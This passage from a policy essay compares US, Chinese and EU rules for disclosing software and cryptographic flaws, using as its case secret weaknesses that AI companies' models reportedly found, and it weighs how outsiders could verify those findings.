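The cost of the July attacks supports her argument. Each took roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices, which is little for a government or a large company with a comparable model. OpenAI's apparent success within about a month of Anthropic's also supports it. A pause by two American companies might delay rivals very little, and it would leave defenders with less warning.

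Her argument is less convincing about theft. If a foreign state would find it easier to steal the work than to repeat it, a pause would reduce the risk, because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been found. But tighter security and limiting access to a small team would deal with much of that risk with fewer drawbacks, and this seems to be roughly what the companies chose.

Both sides have commercial interests. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, a field that relies heavily on lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted her argument in their statement, sell the models that a pause would affect. They left out her point that cryptography owes much of its strength to independent peer review. The secret findings have had far less independent review than the lattice papers.

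### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Once the NSA has a software flaw, the US government usually decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to warn the public or keep the flaw for spying. The process became widely known after the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let attackers read passwords from the memory of web servers. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it, which the agency denied. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017.

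Ten bodies sit on its review board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The FBI takes part through Justice. The NSA takes part through Defense, and also runs the secretariat. The process works like this:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw nobody has made public submits it to the secretariat, which alerts the other members.
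2. Members have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. The interested agencies try to agree on whether to disclose it. If they can't, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally aims to tell the vendor within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

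The criteria fall into four groups. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor can fix it. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, as well as the effects on American companies and relations with other countries. The charter assigns no weights to the criteria, so two boards could apply it honestly to the same flaw and reach opposite decisions.

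An exception important for private codes lets agreements with foreign governments or private companies, including non-disclosure agreements, limit what the government may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino. It then explained that it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review. A seller's contract can therefore keep a flaw from the vendor who could fix it. The charter also excludes, among other things, misconfigured devices and flaws found through open, unclassified research with federal funding.

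Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The second claim seems likely, because the charter was written for products with vendors, and an elliptic curve is not a product and has no vendor. One clause sends flaws in NSA-approved cryptographic functions to the NSA first, but the agency hadn't approved the methods it told operators to remove in December. The charter also mostly concerns flaws the government discovers, and the companies found these weaknesses themselves.

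The process doesn't prohibit offensive use, and agencies keep flaws secret so that they can use them. The best-known example is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA had never made a promise that Microsoft could invoke, and it told the company about the flaw only after someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to attack hospitals, factories and offices around the world.

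### China's two-day reporting rule

China's rules on network product vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. Companies that provide network products in China, including hardware and software, must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must identify the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and the damage it could do. Companies usually have to report before they have a patch, so the ministry holds details of flaws that attackers can still exploit.

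The two-day reporting duty doesn't apply to individual researchers, although the rules encourage them to report flaws. They generally may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, nor release tools made for exploiting it. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore report a Windows bug to Microsoft but couldn't send the details to a foreign coordinator or another foreign company affected by it. Microsoft has responded by giving less advance information to partners in countries with such laws.

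The rules forbid people and organisations to use flaws to endanger network security, but they don't expressly stop the state from using what it receives. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports the ministry receives to bodies with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. Neither finding proves that hackers used a particular company's report, and the increase could also come from more spending on finding zero-days.

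In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. He reported it privately to the volunteers who maintained the tool, as almost any disclosure code would advise. According to Chinese press reports, China's industry ministry then suspended its threat-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly. The penalty was mild, but other Chinese technology companies would have noticed it.

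### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the European Union to report flaws that attackers are already using. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers report through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act applies only from December 2027.

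Suppose a router company gets such evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, including the general nature of the flaw and the attack. If it releases a fix on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November. The company must also tell affected users. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

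The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it can delay doing so on security grounds. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that the arrangement would give many governments a running list of unpatched flaws. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The final law has confidentiality rules but no such ban.

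Even so, the EU's rule is much less useful to a spy agency than China's, because at least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw and the manufacturer doesn't have to hand over a working exploit.

| | US process | China's rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty | Federal agencies | Companies that provide network products in China | Manufacturers that sell in the EU |
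| Which flaws | Non-public ones that the agencies discover | Any flaw in the company's product | Only flaws that attackers are using |
| Deadline | Vendor normally told within seven working days of a decision to disclose | Ministry told within two days | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 |
| Legal force | Executive policy, which a president can change | Binding regulation | Binding law with large fines |
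| Limit on offensive use by the state | None if the board keeps the flaw | None stated | None stated, apart from confidentiality rules |

None of the three would have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the December weaknesses. A Chinese laboratory that found the same thing might also fall outside the two-day rule, because the flaw wouldn't be in its own product. But after Alibaba's suspension, the laboratory would be unlikely to rely on that reading.

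### What outsiders can check

People outside the government can check the July and November findings by running the code for HAWK and verifying the lattice proofs. For the secret weaknesses, they must rely on statements from two AI companies and several officials. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's cyber agency, called the discovery new and valid. His statement is useful because Britain has less reason than the companies to exaggerate what the companies' models can do.

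"New" may mean only new to him. Soghoian points out that nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew. The question is reasonable given the agency's record. According to Kostyuk and Landau (2022), Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 that the agency had subverted a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which made supposedly secure messages easy to decrypt. No public evidence shows that the NSA had known of these weaknesses for years, but if it had, its silence deprived everyone else of the time they now lack for an orderly upgrade.

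The companies could prove more without revealing the method. They could publish a hash of their findings, as Anthropic does for software bugs, which would at least establish the latest date they could have made the discovery. They could also let outsiders choose a random point on a smaller curve, of perhaps 160 bits, and ask for the private key behind it. Known methods would need about 2⁸⁰ steps, so a quick correct answer would be convincing, provided the attack also works on smaller curves. But it would also confirm to every rival that elliptic curves are the right place to look, which may be reason enough to refuse the challenge.

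Nothing comparable would show how a government uses the data. Recording encrypted traffic and decrypting it later doesn't touch the victim's machine, so it leaves none of the traces there that a break-in may leave. The chance of detection in the deterrence condition is then close to zero, and no plausible sanction can make up for that. Misuse by the private firms that received briefings would also be hard to detect. Warnings about encryption have unsettled cryptocurrency markets, as Faisal notes, so someone who knew the exact weakness could profit by trading without disclosing it.

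In 2023 US agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, including ten they had withheld in earlier years, but they don't publish how many they still hold. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can ask for such details but generally can't make the answers public. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in any decision to keep a flaw secret. Several civilian departments already sit on the board that makes these decisions, so it would be more useful to bring attacks on cryptography clearly within the board's remit and to publish the number of flaws it withholds each year.
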